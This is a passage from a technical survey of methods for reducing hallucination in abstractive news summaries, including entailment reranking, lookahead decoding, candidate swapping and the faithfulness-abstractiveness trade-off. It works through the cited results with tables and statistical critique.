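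Developers have stopped using models to generate some kinds of content. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a system for Taiwanese hospitals that sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. The developers told the model to add no new values and required nurses to confirm every note. They judged the remaining risk unacceptable, so the system now displays the recorded vital signs directly.

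## Reranking news summaries by faithfulness

A program that summarises news has to compose its own sentences, which can misstate the article, so several research groups have tried reranking its candidate summaries by faithfulness.

### Entailment scores for beam search candidates

Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) were the first to rerank summaries by faithfulness using entailment classifiers, in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*. They first had crowdworkers, nine per summary, check three systems' summaries of 100 CNN/DM articles. A summary counted as incorrect if it had at least one incorrect sentence. The least abstractive system's summaries were incorrect in 8% of cases, compared with 25% and 26% for the other two. Many errors attached the subject of one clause to the verb of another, as in the claim that Prince George "is due to give birth to her second child".

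To rerank the candidates, they scored each summary S, with sentences s₁ to sₙ, as

score(S) = (1/n) × Σ max N(d, sⱼ)

N(d, sⱼ) is the classifier's probability that source sentence d entails summary sentence sⱼ. The maximum is taken over all sentences in the article, so a summary sentence needs support from only one of them. Because the score is an average, a summary whose three sentences score 0.95, 0.95 and 0.20 ranks above one whose sentences all score 0.65, even though the first very probably contains invented content.

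Falke and colleagues compared five classifiers on 200 validation articles. They drew five candidate summaries per article from a beam of 100 and had crowdworkers label all 1,000 as correct or incorrect. For 107 articles, the candidates included both correct and incorrect summaries, so reranking could affect whether the top one was correct. The table shows how often an incorrect summary ranked first for those 107 articles, and how many of them got a better or worse top summary from each classifier than from the generator's own ranking.

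| Ranked by | Incorrect summary first | Improved | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's probability | 42.1% | – | – |
| DA | 51.4% | 13 | 23 |
| SSE | 45.8% | 18 | 22 |
| ESIM | 39.3% | 23 | 20 |
| InferSent | 38.3% | 24 | 20 |
| BERT | 28.0% | 25 | 10 |

Only BERT clearly helped, but it left two thirds of the errors in place. Its changes split 25 to 10 in its favor. If each change had been equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least that uneven would have occurred less than 2% of the time. DA did no better than a random ranking, which would have put an incorrect summary first 50.7% of the time.

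For the final test, on 100 new articles, Falke and colleagues used ESIM because the fine-tuned BERT classifier was unavailable. ESIM reranked all 100 candidate summaries for each article, and the share of incorrect first choices rose from 26% to 29%. Wan and colleagues later cited this as a failure of the study's best ranker, which was actually BERT and was not used in this test. The rise is also weak evidence of harm. ESIM improved the first choice for 11 articles and worsened it for 14, but coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about 70% of the time, so the safer conclusion is that ESIM made no difference.

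Falke and colleagues suggest two reasons why a classifier with 88.5% accuracy on its own benchmark was of so little use for reranking summaries. The classifiers had been trained on short sentence pairs that read little like news, and they tended to treat shared words as a sign of entailment. In one example, an article reported that a house built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser had opened for inspection the day after his death. A candidate sentence wrongly said that the home "was built for inspection". ESIM gave this sentence a 96% probability of being entailed, against 94% for a correct one. BERT scored the correct sentence higher, but only by 99% to 96%.

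Pool size may have been a third reason. Reranking selects the candidate with the highest score, which can be an incorrect one that the classifier overrated. If 2% of candidates were incorrect but scored near the top, and these errors were independent, a pool of five would contain at least one about 10% of the time and a pool of 100 about 87% of the time. The real difference must be smaller because candidates from one beam resemble each other, but a result on five candidates still may not hold for 100.

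In *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models*, Barrantes, Herudek and Wang (2020) repeated the ranking with classifiers trained on Adversarial NLI, a collection of examples that people wrote to fool existing classifiers. They reported significantly higher accuracy. This fits the BERT result and suggests that the weak part of the 2019 experiment was the checker.

### Choosing among four systems

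Maynez and colleagues built a different kind of pool, with one summary from each of the four systems in their XSum annotation study. A BERT classifier then picked the summary that the article most probably entailed. In a second version, they trained the classifier further on their annotators' labels and tested it only on articles it had not trained on.

| Summary chosen | Faithful | Faithful or true | ROUGE-1 |
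|---|---|---|---|
| Always BertS2S, the best single system | 26.9% | 34.7% | 38.42 |
| By entailment | 31.5% | 38.6% | 35.93 |
| By entailment, after tuning on human labels | 31.7% | 38.8% | 37.31 |

The gain over BertS2S is 4.6 points, or 23 of the 500 articles. Picking a system at random for each article would have given about 23.5%, so the classifier's gain over random choice is larger. The classifier probably also missed faithful summaries for many articles. If the four systems had made their errors independently, about 66% of articles would have had at least one faithful summary. The true share is lower, because some articles are hard for every system.

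ROUGE-1, the single-word version of ROUGE, fell by about 2.5 points. Some drop was inevitable because the other three systems all scored at least six points below BertS2S on this measure. It is also unclear how much the drop matters, since three quarters of the references themselves contain unsupported content. Tuning on human labels recovered more than half of the lost ROUGE but raised faithfulness by only 0.2 points, or one article in 500.

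### A composite score fitted to human ratings

Wan and colleagues returned to candidates from a single beam, with a stronger generator (BART, with 406 million parameters), a beam of ten and a more elaborate score. They worried that ranking by any one checker would reward that checker's quirks, so they combined four:

- FactCC is a classifier that learned from sentences with artificial errors.
- DAE checks the grammatical links between words, such as the link between a verb and its subject, and reports an error rate.
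- BS-Fact matches each word of the summary to the most similar word in the article and averages the similarities.
- QuestEval generates questions and compares the answers.

A linear regression on human faithfulness labels supplied the weights:

composite = 0.29 × FactCC − 0.29 × DAE + 1.97 × BS-Fact + 0.94 × QuestEval − 1.91

The table gives the XSum averages for the most probable summary from a beam of two and from a beam of ten, the one of the ten candidates that each checker scores highest, and the summary with the highest composite score.

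| Checker | Most probable of 2 | Most probable of 10 | Best of 10 | Composite's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 22.98 | 22.97 | 41.93 | 40.11 |
| DAE error rate | 64.62 | 63.49 | 50.82 | 51.48 |
| BS-Fact | 89.38 | 89.45 | 90.15 | 89.79 |
| QuestEval | 36.82 | 37.05 | 41.17 | 40.10 |

On XSum, widening the beam hardly changed the scores of the most probable summary. On CNN/DM, widening the beam alone raised the most probable summary's FactCC score from 76.0 to 84.2. The composite came close to the best available score on most of the checkers at once, which looks like a success, and FactCC rose by 17 points.

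Human raters saw a much smaller improvement. They found no factual error in 49.5% of the reranked XSum summaries, compared with 43.5% for ordinary beam search, a difference of 12 articles out of 200. The standard error of that difference would be about five percentage points if the two sets of ratings were independent, but it is probably somewhat smaller because both methods summarised the same articles. On CNN/DM, the share rose from 98.0% to 98.5%, a difference of one summary.

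The gap between 17 points and six is unsurprising, because FactCC was one of the ranker's selection criteria. When Wan and colleagues ranked by FactCC alone, FactCC rose to 41.93, but the DAE error rate (63.47) and QuestEval (37.01) were almost unchanged. Ranking by DAE alone raised FactCC only from 22.97 to 23.27. If selecting for FactCC had made the summaries much more faithful, scores from the other checkers should have improved at least somewhat.

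The regression weights are misleading for a similar reason. BS-Fact has by far the largest weight, but its scores barely vary between candidates, so it had little influence on the choice. The average composite score rose by about 12 points out of 100. When each checker's change is multiplied by its weight, FactCC and DAE account for about 70% of that rise and BS-Fact for about 6%. On XSum, however, FactCC and DAE had linear correlations with human judgements of only 0.07 and 0.03. Their rank correlations were better, at 0.19 and 0.33, but a ranker for XSum should probably still have relied on them less. The regression was fitted to XSum and CNN/DM labels together, and on CNN/DM the linear correlations were much higher, at 0.36 and 0.27.

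Wan and colleagues also tested the composite on WikiHow, a collection of how-to articles, and the scores from all four checkers improved again. This is weak evidence for using the composite outside news, because it is built from those same four checkers and nobody rated the summaries.

### Scoring summaries before they are finished

Reranking can only choose from what beam search has kept. If every candidate begins with the same wrong name, none of them is worth choosing. Wan and colleagues' second method, lookahead, applies the faithfulness score while the summary is still being written. For each promising next token, the generator completes the summary greedily, a checker scores the completed text, and the result counts towards the choice of token:

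f(yₜ) = log P(y₁, …, yₜ | x) + w × max h(y₁, …, yₜ₊ₗ, x)

The first term is the ordinary log probability of the summary so far. In the second, h is the faithfulness score of a completion that runs l tokens ahead, and w is the weight given to that score. The maximum matters only when there are several completions for each token. Wan and colleagues looked ahead to the end of the summary, considered the five most probable tokens at each step, and used BS-Fact for h because it is quick to compute. They set w to 55 on XSum and 25 on CNN/DM.

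In the earlier example of the museum that will reopen in June, the generator gave "spring" a probability of 0.20 and "June" 0.15, so their logarithms differ by 0.29. With w = 55, the decoder chooses "June" if its completed summary scores more than 0.0052 higher than the one with "spring", on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight has to be this large because BS-Fact scores lie so close together. The summary also has to be completed before it is scored. When Wan and colleagues scored the unfinished text instead, greedy decoding's DAE error rate on XSum fell only from 65.4 to 64.1, compared with 60.5 for the full lookahead.

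Human raters preferred lookahead on almost every measure. The informativeness figures below come from a separate test, in which raters picked the most and least informative of five summaries. Each figure is the percentage of times raters picked a method's summary as most informative, minus the percentage of times they picked it as least informative.

| Decoding method | Major error, XSum | No error, XSum | No error, CNN/DM | Informativeness, XSum | Informativeness, CNN/DM |
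|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 55.0% | 32.0% | 81.5% | −20.5 | −23.8 |
| Greedy | 43.0% | 45.0% | 92.5% | 3.0 | −8.2 |
| Beam search | 44.5% | 43.5% | 98.0% | 1.8 | 8.5 |
| Beam search with reranking | 36.5% | 49.5% | 98.5% | 1.0 | −2.8 |
| Beam search with lookahead | 31.5% | 56.5% | 98.5% | 17.7 | 31.0 |

The 13-point gain over beam search on XSum is unlikely to be due to chance. The informativeness result is also valuable because a system can avoid errors by being vague, which lookahead evidently did not do. However, raters agreed only weakly on informativeness, and the lookahead summaries stayed closer to the article's wording.

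Reranking scored higher than lookahead on FactCC (40.1 against 23.4), although raters found fewer errors with lookahead. Lookahead's FactCC score was barely above that of ordinary beam search. The DAE error rate, which lookahead did not use, fell to 50.0 and was a better guide here. Using lookahead to produce the beam and the composite to rerank it lowered the DAE error rate further, to 41.0, but Wan and colleagues did not have people rate that combination.

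Sridhar and Visser (2022), in *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization*, built a similar method around entailment. Their system completes each partial summary greedily, computes the probability that the article entails the result, and combines it with the generator's probability for the next token. It waits until the summary has a minimum number of words, because very short beginnings tend to lead to the same completion. In one example, a crash involving the tennis player Venus Williams had killed a 78-year-old man, but all five candidates from ordinary beam search contained the false claim that Williams had died. With a modest weight on entailment, no candidate contained that claim. Reranking the original five could not have avoided the error, so the example is a good argument for intervening during generation.

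The overall improvement was small, however. Four raters scored 50 summaries from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, and the average rose from 3.37 to 3.48. The four automatic scores gave conflicting results on XSum, and on CNN/DM they were all lower than for ordinary beam search.

### The cost of looking ahead, and a way to avoid it

On one V100 graphics processor, Wan and colleagues needed about two hours to summarise the XSum test set greedily, four hours with beam search and 33 hours with lookahead. Lookahead took about 70 hours on CNN/DM. Most of the lookahead work goes into completions that the method scores once and discards. They counted no extra time for reranking because they had already computed the scores for their evaluation, but a working system would have to run four checkers on ten candidates for every article.

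Their solution was distillation, which here means training a second generator to imitate the output of the slow method. The student starts from a version of BART that has not yet learned to summarise. Its training loss has two parts:

loss = loss on the human reference + λ × loss on the teacher's summary

They set λ to 1, so both texts counted equally. The student then decoded greedily. On XSum, the DAE error rate was 65.4 for ordinary greedy decoding, 52.5 for the lookahead teacher and 58.0 for its student. The student kept a little over half of the teacher's improvement and took 0.49 seconds per summary instead of 3.00. A student of a simpler reranker, which used only BS-Fact, had an error rate of 58.8, compared with 56.3 for its teacher.

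A student can also serve as the teacher for the next round. After two rounds with the simpler reranker, the student did better than the original teacher on all four checkers, and after five rounds its DAE error rate had fallen to 45.9. Its ROUGE-L score, another measure of overlap with the reference, fell from 36.6 in the first round to 33.6 in the fifth. These results need some caution because each round selects summaries for their similarity to the article's words, which encourages copying, and nobody rated any of the students' summaries.

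*HALLUCANA* (Li, Dayanik and colleagues, 2024) adapts lookahead to large language models writing biographies and reduces the computation in a different way. It looks ahead only at uncertain steps, where the entropy of the next token exceeds a threshold, and continues each of the three most probable tokens for eight tokens. Because there is no source text to check against, a small classifier uses the model's internal state to estimate whether the continuation is true. The method therefore targets factuality instead of faithfulness.

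Li and colleagues found that a weighted sum of probability and truth score could still select a very probable token with a low truth score. They therefore added a threshold that removes continuations with low truth scores. If all three continuations fall below it, the model ends the sentence. The method raised a combined measure of accuracy, detail and willingness to answer by up to 2.5 times, and used less than a sixth of the computation of competing methods.

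### Making candidates by swapping names and numbers

Another option when the candidate pool is poor is to create better candidates. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*, observed that many extrinsic hallucinations on XSum are names or quantities. Their method finds names, dates and numbers in a finished summary that do not occur in the article, and replaces each with something of the same type from the article, producing a set of nearly identical candidates. For instance, a summary generated by BART had Ban Ki-moon winning a second term as head of the United Nations in 2007. The method replaced 2007 with 21 June 2011, the date given in the article.

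Ordinary entailment classifiers did not choose well among sentences that differ by a word or two, so Chen and colleagues trained their own selector. They took XSum references whose names and numbers all occur in the article and treated them as faithful. Swapping in other names and numbers from the same article gave them unfaithful versions. The training loss for each pair is

loss = −log ŷ₊ − log(1 − ŷ₋) + max(0, ŷ₋ − ŷ₊ + γ)

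ŷ₊ and ŷ₋ are the probabilities of being faithful that the selector gives to the genuine and the altered summary. The first two terms teach it to label each correctly. The last penalises it when the genuine summary fails to score higher by at least a margin γ, which they set to 0.

The selector changed 13.3% of BART's summaries on the XSum test set. In 38.4% of cases there was nothing to swap, and in the remaining 48.3% it kept the original. Two experts then judged 95 of the changed summaries:

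| | Faithful | Extrinsic hallucination | Intrinsic hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 23.8% | 71.7% | 1.7% |
| After the change | 59.5% | 9.2% | 29.1% |

The improvement among the summaries that reranking changed is large, even with a margin of error of about 12 points. Averaged over the whole test set, the improvement is roughly five points, close to what Maynez and colleagues gained by choosing among systems.

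The method increases intrinsic hallucinations because the selector can still choose a wrong replacement when the article contains no correct one. BART had written that the former German chancellor Helmut Kohl died at the age of 87, which was true but not in the article, and the method changed 87 to 39. In another case, the summary correctly said that police had arrested three fugitives, which could be inferred from the article, but the method changed the number to two because the word "three" did not appear there. These errors may be worse than the ones they replaced, because a wrong number taken from the article is harder for a reader to notice. It is also harder for a later checker to detect, since Godbole and Jia found checkers especially weak on unsupported claims that share most of their words with the source. Rejecting the summary or deleting the doubtful detail would have been safer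 in cases like Kohl's, but the selector could only choose between the original and its altered versions.

### Reranking newer generators

Later researchers have been more careful about separating the score that picks a summary from the score that grades it. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization Using Minimum Bayes Risk*, leave out any result where the two are identical. They used two recent checkers, FENICE and FIZZ, both of which extract individual facts from a summary before scoring it. With 16 candidates for each CNN/DM article, ranking by FENICE had very different effects on the FIZZ score depending on how the candidates arose:

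| Candidates | FIZZ without reranking | FIZZ after ranking by FENICE |
|---|---|---|
| Random samples from three older summarisers | 39.4 | 55.8 |
| A diverse form of beam search, same summarisers | 68.4 | 68.9 |
| Random samples from Llama 3 | 25.0 | 31.1 |

For the older summarisers, selection raised the score of random samples by about 16 points but hardly changed that of beam search candidates, which started much higher. The reranked samples still scored lower than beam search output without reranking. Selection also raised the score of a large language model (the Llama 3 row), although this score isn't comparable with the others because Llama 3's summaries are longer and written in a different style. The best available samples from the older summarisers averaged 84.2, but they were chosen by highest FIZZ score, so the average includes FIZZ's mistakes.

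Soetedjo and colleagues' preferred method adds a second score that measures how well a candidate agrees with other samples. In their human evaluation of 50 CNN/DM articles, the best version averaged 4.87 out of 5 for factuality, compared with 4.79 for ordinary decoding and 4.74 for the agreement score alone. These ratings are so close to the maximum that CNN/DM leaves little room to distinguish between methods.

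In *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025) had an eight-billion-parameter Llama model summarise the arguments on one side of a political issue. Reranking, in which the model generated nine summaries and another model picked the best, gave more faithful and more complete results than having the model criticise and revise its own work or debate with copies of itself.

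A checker used for reranking should be judged by how often it prefers the better of two summaries of the same article, since all the candidates come from one article. One test used 370 summaries with known errors to measure both this and how well a checker's scores tracked true faithfulness over the whole set. A prompted language model had the highest correlation, 0.71, but picked the better summary only 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. AlignScore, a smaller trained checker, had a correlation of 0.65 and picked correctly 77% of the time. One likely reason for the language model's low score is that a model asked for a whole-number rating gives many summaries the same one.

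Researchers are also still combining checkers, as Wan and colleagues did. *Faithfulness metric fusion* (2025) compares ways of scoring a conversation summary point by point. The average over all points matched human ratings best, followed by the score of the least faithful point. The human ratings were also averages, which favours the averaging method. The lowest score would be more useful for a filter meant to exclude any invented content.

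### Training the generator on the results

A reranker's choices can also serve as training data. Ri and colleagues trained their Llama model to prefer the summaries that the reranker ranked highly, and its output improved further, especially in faithfulness. This method resembles Wan and colleagues' distillation, except that the model also learns from the rejected summaries.

Most of the words in an unfaithful summary are usually fine, so judging the summary as a whole is imprecise. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) penalise only the unsupported words. They had four small language models summarise news articles and chat conversations, then had GPT-4o mark every span inconsistent with the source, which gave them 111,897 training summaries. The smallest model, with one billion parameters, produced unfaithful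 summaries for 64% of the CNN/DM articles, and the largest, with eight billion, for 17%.

They compared three ways of using the marked spans, each with a weight ε that sets how much the bad examples count. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training on marked tokens by adding ε × log p to the loss, where p is the token's probability. Unlikelihood training adds −ε × log(1 − p) instead. Both push p down, but gradient ascent keeps pushing hard even when the token is already very unlikely. When p falls from 0.01 to 0.001, log p drops by 2.3, while −log(1 − p) drops by only 0.009. This continued pressure may be why gradient ascent worked only with ε around 0.01 and, at higher values, could destroy the model's ability to write coherent text. Unlikelihood training still helped with ε at 0.7.

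The third method, task vector negation, works on the network's weights θ directly. It trains one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones, and records how far each moved from the original:

θ(new) = θ(original) + (1 − ε) × change from faithful summaries − ε × change from unfaithful summaries

On SAMSum, a collection of chat conversations, the eight-billion-parameter model trained only on faithful summaries scored 4.58 out of 5 for consistency, as judged by GPT-4o. Gradient ascent raised this to 4.64, unlikelihood training to 4.75 and task vector negation to 4.76. Unlike a reranker, the trained model needs no extra candidates or checks when it writes a summary.

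The evidence is weaker than the size of the training set suggests. GPT-4o both marked the errors and judged the results, so the models may partly have learned to avoid what GPT-4o flags as errors. AlignScore, which was not used to mark errors, also rose, from 0.900 to between 0.918 and 0.928. BARTScore mostly fell, but Huang and colleagues discounted it because it depends on token probabilities that their training deliberately lowers. They did not have people rate the summaries, nor did they compare the trained models with reranking the untrained models' output.

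## Separating faithfulness from copying

A summary that repeats sentences from its article is nearly always faithful, so a generator can get higher faithfulness ratings by copying more. *FEQA* (2020) reported that factual errors become more frequent as summary sentences depart further from the article. A method that reduces errors may therefore have made a generator better at rewording, or only made it reword less. To tell which, researchers must compare the method with a generator that copies just as much.

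### Comparing systems that copy equally

In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2022) made such a comparison for very short summaries. They measured copying by coverage, the percentage of a summary's words that also occur in the article. They sorted their training pairs into four groups by the coverage of the reference and trained a separate BART model on each group. These control models had no special training for faithfulness and differed mainly in how much their references copied. They also trained a fifth model, the baseline, on all the data.

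For an article about outsourcing, the model from the least extractive group generated "Conduct an initial search for qualified contractors and freelancers". The model from the most extractive group generated "Look for contractors and freelancers to bid on the work", in which every word comes from the article.

Three crowdworkers judged each model's summaries of 200 articles, and the faithfulness score is the percentage of votes for "faithful". These are the results for Gigaword, where the task is to write a headline from an article's first sentence:

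| Training group | Coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least copying) | 50.3 | 71.8 |
| 2 | 60.6 | 79.5 |
| 3 | 73.6 | 86.7 |
| 4 (most copying) | 86.9 | 89.2 |

The line through these four points is the faithfulness-abstractiveness curve. It estimates how faithful an ordinary BART model would be at a given level of copying, and a method gets credit only for how far it scores above the curve at its own level of copying. The curve flattens as copying increases. Each extra point of coverage adds about 0.74 points of faithfulness between the first two groups, but only 0.19 between the last two.

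Loss truncation, the method of skipping high-loss training examples, shows how to read the curve. It scored 87.2 for faithfulness against the baseline's 83.3, which looks like a clear success. Its coverage was 79.55, which lies 44% of the way from group 3 to group 4, so the curve predicts

86.67 + 0.44 × (89.17 − 86.67) ≈ 87.8

Loss truncation therefore scores 0.6 points lower than an ordinary model that copies as much. The table gives the same calculation for the other systems. "DAE training" means training only on the words that the DAE checker labels as factual.

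| System | Coverage, Gigaword | Faithfulness, Gigaword | Distance from curve, Gigaword | Distance from curve, WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.1 | 83.3 | −3.8 | −1.2 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| DAE training | 78.2 | 86.3 | −1.2 | +0.3 |
| Selector, balanced threshold | 64.6 | 84.2 | +2.5 | +1.2 |
| Selector, strict threshold | 79.9 | 88.0 | +0.1 | +0.5 |

(For WikiHow, the paper appears to have swapped the coverage and faithfulness columns of its control models. The distances here assume so, and they then agree with its conclusions.)

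Loss truncation failed on both collections, and DAE training passed only on WikiHow. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement from such methods comes from copying, but their Gigaword numbers don't quite support that. Loss truncation raised coverage by 3.4 points, which accounts for only 0.6 points of faithfulness on this part of the curve, yet faithfulness rose by 3.8. Most of the gain came from moving closer to the curve, because the baseline started well below it. It is safer to conclude that loss truncation did no better than training on a more suitable quarter of the data, which is still disappointing for a more complicated method.

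The selector is a filter of the kind described at the start, with a threshold followed by a preference for novelty. The four control models each write a summary, which makes a pool with varying amounts of copying. A FactCC checker, trained further on the human judgements, scores the four, and the selector returns the most abstractive one that clears the threshold. Ladhak and colleagues set the threshold in two ways. One balances the two kinds of checker error. The other maximises

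F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

where P is the share of passed summaries that are faithful and R is the share of faithful summaries that pass. A small β gives more weight to P and so produces a stricter threshold. As β fell from 0.5 to 0.1 on Gigaword, faithfulness rose from 76.8 to 88.0 and coverage from 54.8 to 79.9. The stricter filter did return more copied text, as the museum example suggested it would.

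The selector beat the curve at every setting on Gigaword, by up to 2.8 points. But with 200 articles, the standard error of a single faithfulness score is about 1.5 to 2.5 points, and the settings all chose from the same summaries, so their results aren't independent. The novelty can also be slight. For example, the selector chose a summary with the word "fluids" where the baseline summary had "water".

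A selector that used human votes instead of the checker, choosing the most abstractive summary that people considered faithful, had a faithfulness score of 98.0 at a coverage of 63.6. The real selector scored 84.2 at almost the same coverage. The 98.0 is somewhat inflated because the same votes were used to choose and grade the summaries. Even so, nearly every article had a good candidate, which the checker often failed to identify.

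### Pushing one model away from its source

Ladhak and colleagues had to train four extra models to draw their curve. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, took a single trained model and changed how much it copied while it was writing. Their method multiplies the probability of a summary by a discount for every fragment it copies:

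discount = 2^(−L²/h²)

L is the length of the copied fragment in tokens, and h is the length at which the discount equals one half. With h = 4, a fragment of four tokens halves the probability and a fragment of eight divides it by 16. Because the length is squared, one long quotation lowers the probability more than several short ones of the same total length. Dividing by the discount instead of multiplying by it rewards copying.

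They also needed a measure of abstractiveness that notices long copied passages with small changes, which coverage does not. Their measure is called MINT:

MINT = 1 − harmonic mean of (p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄, lcsr)

Here p₁ to p₄ are the shares of the summary's single words, word pairs, triples and quadruples that occur in the source. lcsr is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, divided by the length of the summary. Suppose a summary repeats the 13-word museum sentence but writes "roof work" for "roof repairs". The five values are 0.92, 0.83, 0.73, 0.60 and 0.92. Their harmonic mean is 0.78, so MINT is 0.22, or 22%. The full measure also smooths the counts slightly. Free rewrites score close to 100% because they share hardly any triples or quadruples with the source.

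Dreyer and colleagues trained BART models on different news collections and generated 600 summaries for each of 17 combinations of model and copying setting. For each of the 10,200 summaries, three crowdworkers judged whether one randomly chosen sentence was consistent with the source. The table compares each model's normal output with its output under the strongest discount on copying. The last column uses each model's trend line to estimate its faithfulness at a MINT of 50%.

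| Training data | MINT, normal | Faithful, normal | MINT, discounted | Faithful, discounted | Faithful at MINT 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM | 17.6% | 91.2% | 70.8% | 76.7% | 84.4% |
| Multi-News, first 800 words | 37.0% | 73.5% | 76.2% | 53.5% | 68.9% |
| Multi-News, first 500 words | 45.9% | 66.5% | 79.7% | 46.5% | 64.4% |
| XSum | 80.8% | 45.3% | 88.3% | 40.7% | 56.7% |

Every model became less faithful as it copied less. In one example, a panda cub at the National Zoo made its debut in a five-minute live stream. Two summaries that stayed fairly close to the source were correct, but the most abstractive one described a live-streamed birth lasting five minutes.

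Copying does not explain the whole difference between the models. At equal abstractiveness, the CNN/DM model would still be about 28 points more faithful than the XSum model. (The XSum figure is a slight extrapolation, since that model's MINT never fell below 55.8%.) The two Multi-News models suggest that the training data causes this gap. Cutting the articles to 500 words removed text that the references relied on, and the model trained on the shortened articles was less faithful throughout. This is further evidence that training on references the source does not support teaches a generator to hallucinate.

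A mild discount raised the CNN/DM model's MINT from 17.6% to 43.5% while lowering faithfulness by about four points. Raters judging informativeness and coherence preferred the resulting summaries to the normal output. On XSum, where the summaries were already very abstractive, they preferred the normal output.

Dreyer and colleagues propose ranking systems by a weighted average, (2 × faithfulness + MINT) / 3. On CNN/DM it places BART (91.2% faithful, MINT 16.8%) above an older copying network (92.5% and 5.5%), which seems fair. But it also gives the CNN/DM model its best score under the strongest discount, when nearly a quarter of the judged sentences were wrong. Like any weighted sum, it lets novel wording make up for invented content. Ladhak and colleagues' comparison avoids this by holding copying fixed.

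Both studies used BART, and the trade-off may be weaker in later generators. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *UniSumEval*, had people check 2,025 summaries from nine models. The correlation between abstractiveness and faithfulness was −0.24 for two older summarisers, −0.14 for four open language models and 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero, for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1. The last group averaged 96% to 97% faithful sentences, and with so few errors a correlation would be hard to detect. Still, a strong generator evidently can reword heavily without inventing much, and a filter that rejected its rewordings would then improve accuracy little.

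### How much of lookahead's gain is copying

Wan and colleagues addressed the same concern about lookahead, which scores the likely completion of a summary before choosing each word. Compared with beam search, lookahead raised the share of error-free summaries by 29.89% and lowered MINT by 7.27% on the 200 XSum articles with human ratings. They point out that the gain in error-free summaries is about four times the drop in MINT.

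That ratio makes the trade-off look better than it is, because the two percentages are relative to different starting values. Faithfulness rose from 43.5% to 56.5%, or 13 points. If ordinary beam search had a MINT of about 81%, as in Dreyer and colleagues' XSum test, a relative fall of 7.27% is about six points. The ratio in points is therefore closer to two than to four. More importantly, neither ratio measures how much the same amount of copying would have raised faithfulness without lookahead.

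Wan and colleagues did not plot a control curve, but Dreyer and colleagues' results can serve as a rough one because both teams used BART on XSum. A simple reward for copying lowered MINT from 80.8% to 74.5% and raised faithfulness from 45.3% to 51.7%, so faithfulness rose about one point for each point that MINT fell. At that rate, copying would account for about six points of lookahead's 13-point gain in faithfulness, and better content would account for the other seven.

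Those seven points are uncertain because the two teams used different articles and rating scales, and the standard error of the 13-point gain is about five points. But even when a stronger copying reward lowered MINT to 55.8%, faithfulness reached only 53.7%, below lookahead's 56.5%. On XSum, copying alone does not seem to make a generator as faithful as lookahead did.

Wan and colleagues also tried a variant that scores each completion with the weighted sum mentioned earlier, giving BS-Fact a weight of 0.75 and MINT 0.25. Even with the smaller weight, MINT pushes strongly towards rewording, because a four-point rise in MINT adds about as much to the score as the 1.3-point rise in average BS-Fact that lookahead had achieved. On XSum, the variant recovered some abstractiveness but lost a little faithfulness. On CNN/DM, it was slightly more abstractive, and Wan and colleagues report that faithfulness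 improved too. This suggests that at least some of lookahead's copying was unnecessary, although beam search was already 98% error-free on CNN/DM, so there was little room to improve.

### Promoting word pairs from the source

*BLooP* (Iyer and Caragea, 2026) instead encourages copying. Before the model starts writing, the method lists every pair of adjacent tokens within the article's sentences. At each step, it looks up the token just written and adds a fixed bonus α to the raw score of every token that follows it somewhere in the article. It adds no bonus when the model was about to end the summary, so that the text is not prolonged. The method needs no training and only one table lookup per step, so it takes much less computation than lookahead.

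For Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, α is 3, so the bonus multiplies a token's odds by e³, or about 20. In the earlier museum example, the model had just written "in" and preferred "spring" (0.20) to "June" (0.15). If "in June" is the only matching pair in the article, the bonus raises "June" to 0.78 and cuts "spring" to 0.05. But if the article also mentions that the museum opened in 1950, "1950" receives the same bonus. The method favours the source's wording and cannot check whether a detail belongs in the sentence.

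In the human evaluation, annotators compared Llama's summaries of 50 news articles with and without BLooP. They judged the BLooP summary more faithful for 18% of articles and less faithful for 8%, with 74% tied. Iyer and Caragea call this a significant improvement, but the difference is nine articles against four, and coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time. The two versions were about equally informative, at 48% to 52%. Oddly, every pair tied on readability and none tied on informativeness, which raises doubts about how carefully the annotators compared them.

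The gains on automatic metrics are harder to dismiss as chance, but these metrics do not measure faithfulness. ROUGE and BARTScore compared the summaries with the references, and CNN/DM references copy a lot from the articles. For an article about Paul Aldridge, the departing chief executive of the football club Sheffield Wednesday, all three tested models copied a 24-word sentence about his career word for word with BLooP, and none did without it. The reference repeats much of that sentence, so copying it raises the score.

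The same article shows how a summary can make a false statement using only word pairs from the source. With BLooP, the Gemma 2 model wrote that Aldridge "said the trio would form" a committee. The club's chairman had said this, but "Aldridge said" also occurs in the article, so every pair in the false statement qualified for the bonus. Without BLooP, Gemma made a different mistake and put Aldridge on the committee.

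Iyer and Caragea accept that BLooP makes summaries less abstractive but argue that it copies selectively. They looked at words that occur in the reference but not in the article. Llama's summaries of CNN/DM articles contained 4.0% of these words without BLooP and 2.0% with it. Among the words in Llama's summaries that were not in the article, the share that matched the reference rose from 4.8% to 4.9% with BLooP. This 0.1-point rise is weak evidence of selective copying, given that the summaries lost half of the new words that matched the reference.

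BLooP only promotes the source's wording, so any gain in faithfulness has to come through copying. This makes it close to a control model itself. It is still unclear whether copying in pairs improves faithfulness more than other ways of copying the same amount, because Iyer and Caragea did not make that comparison.

### When readers want copying, and when they want additions

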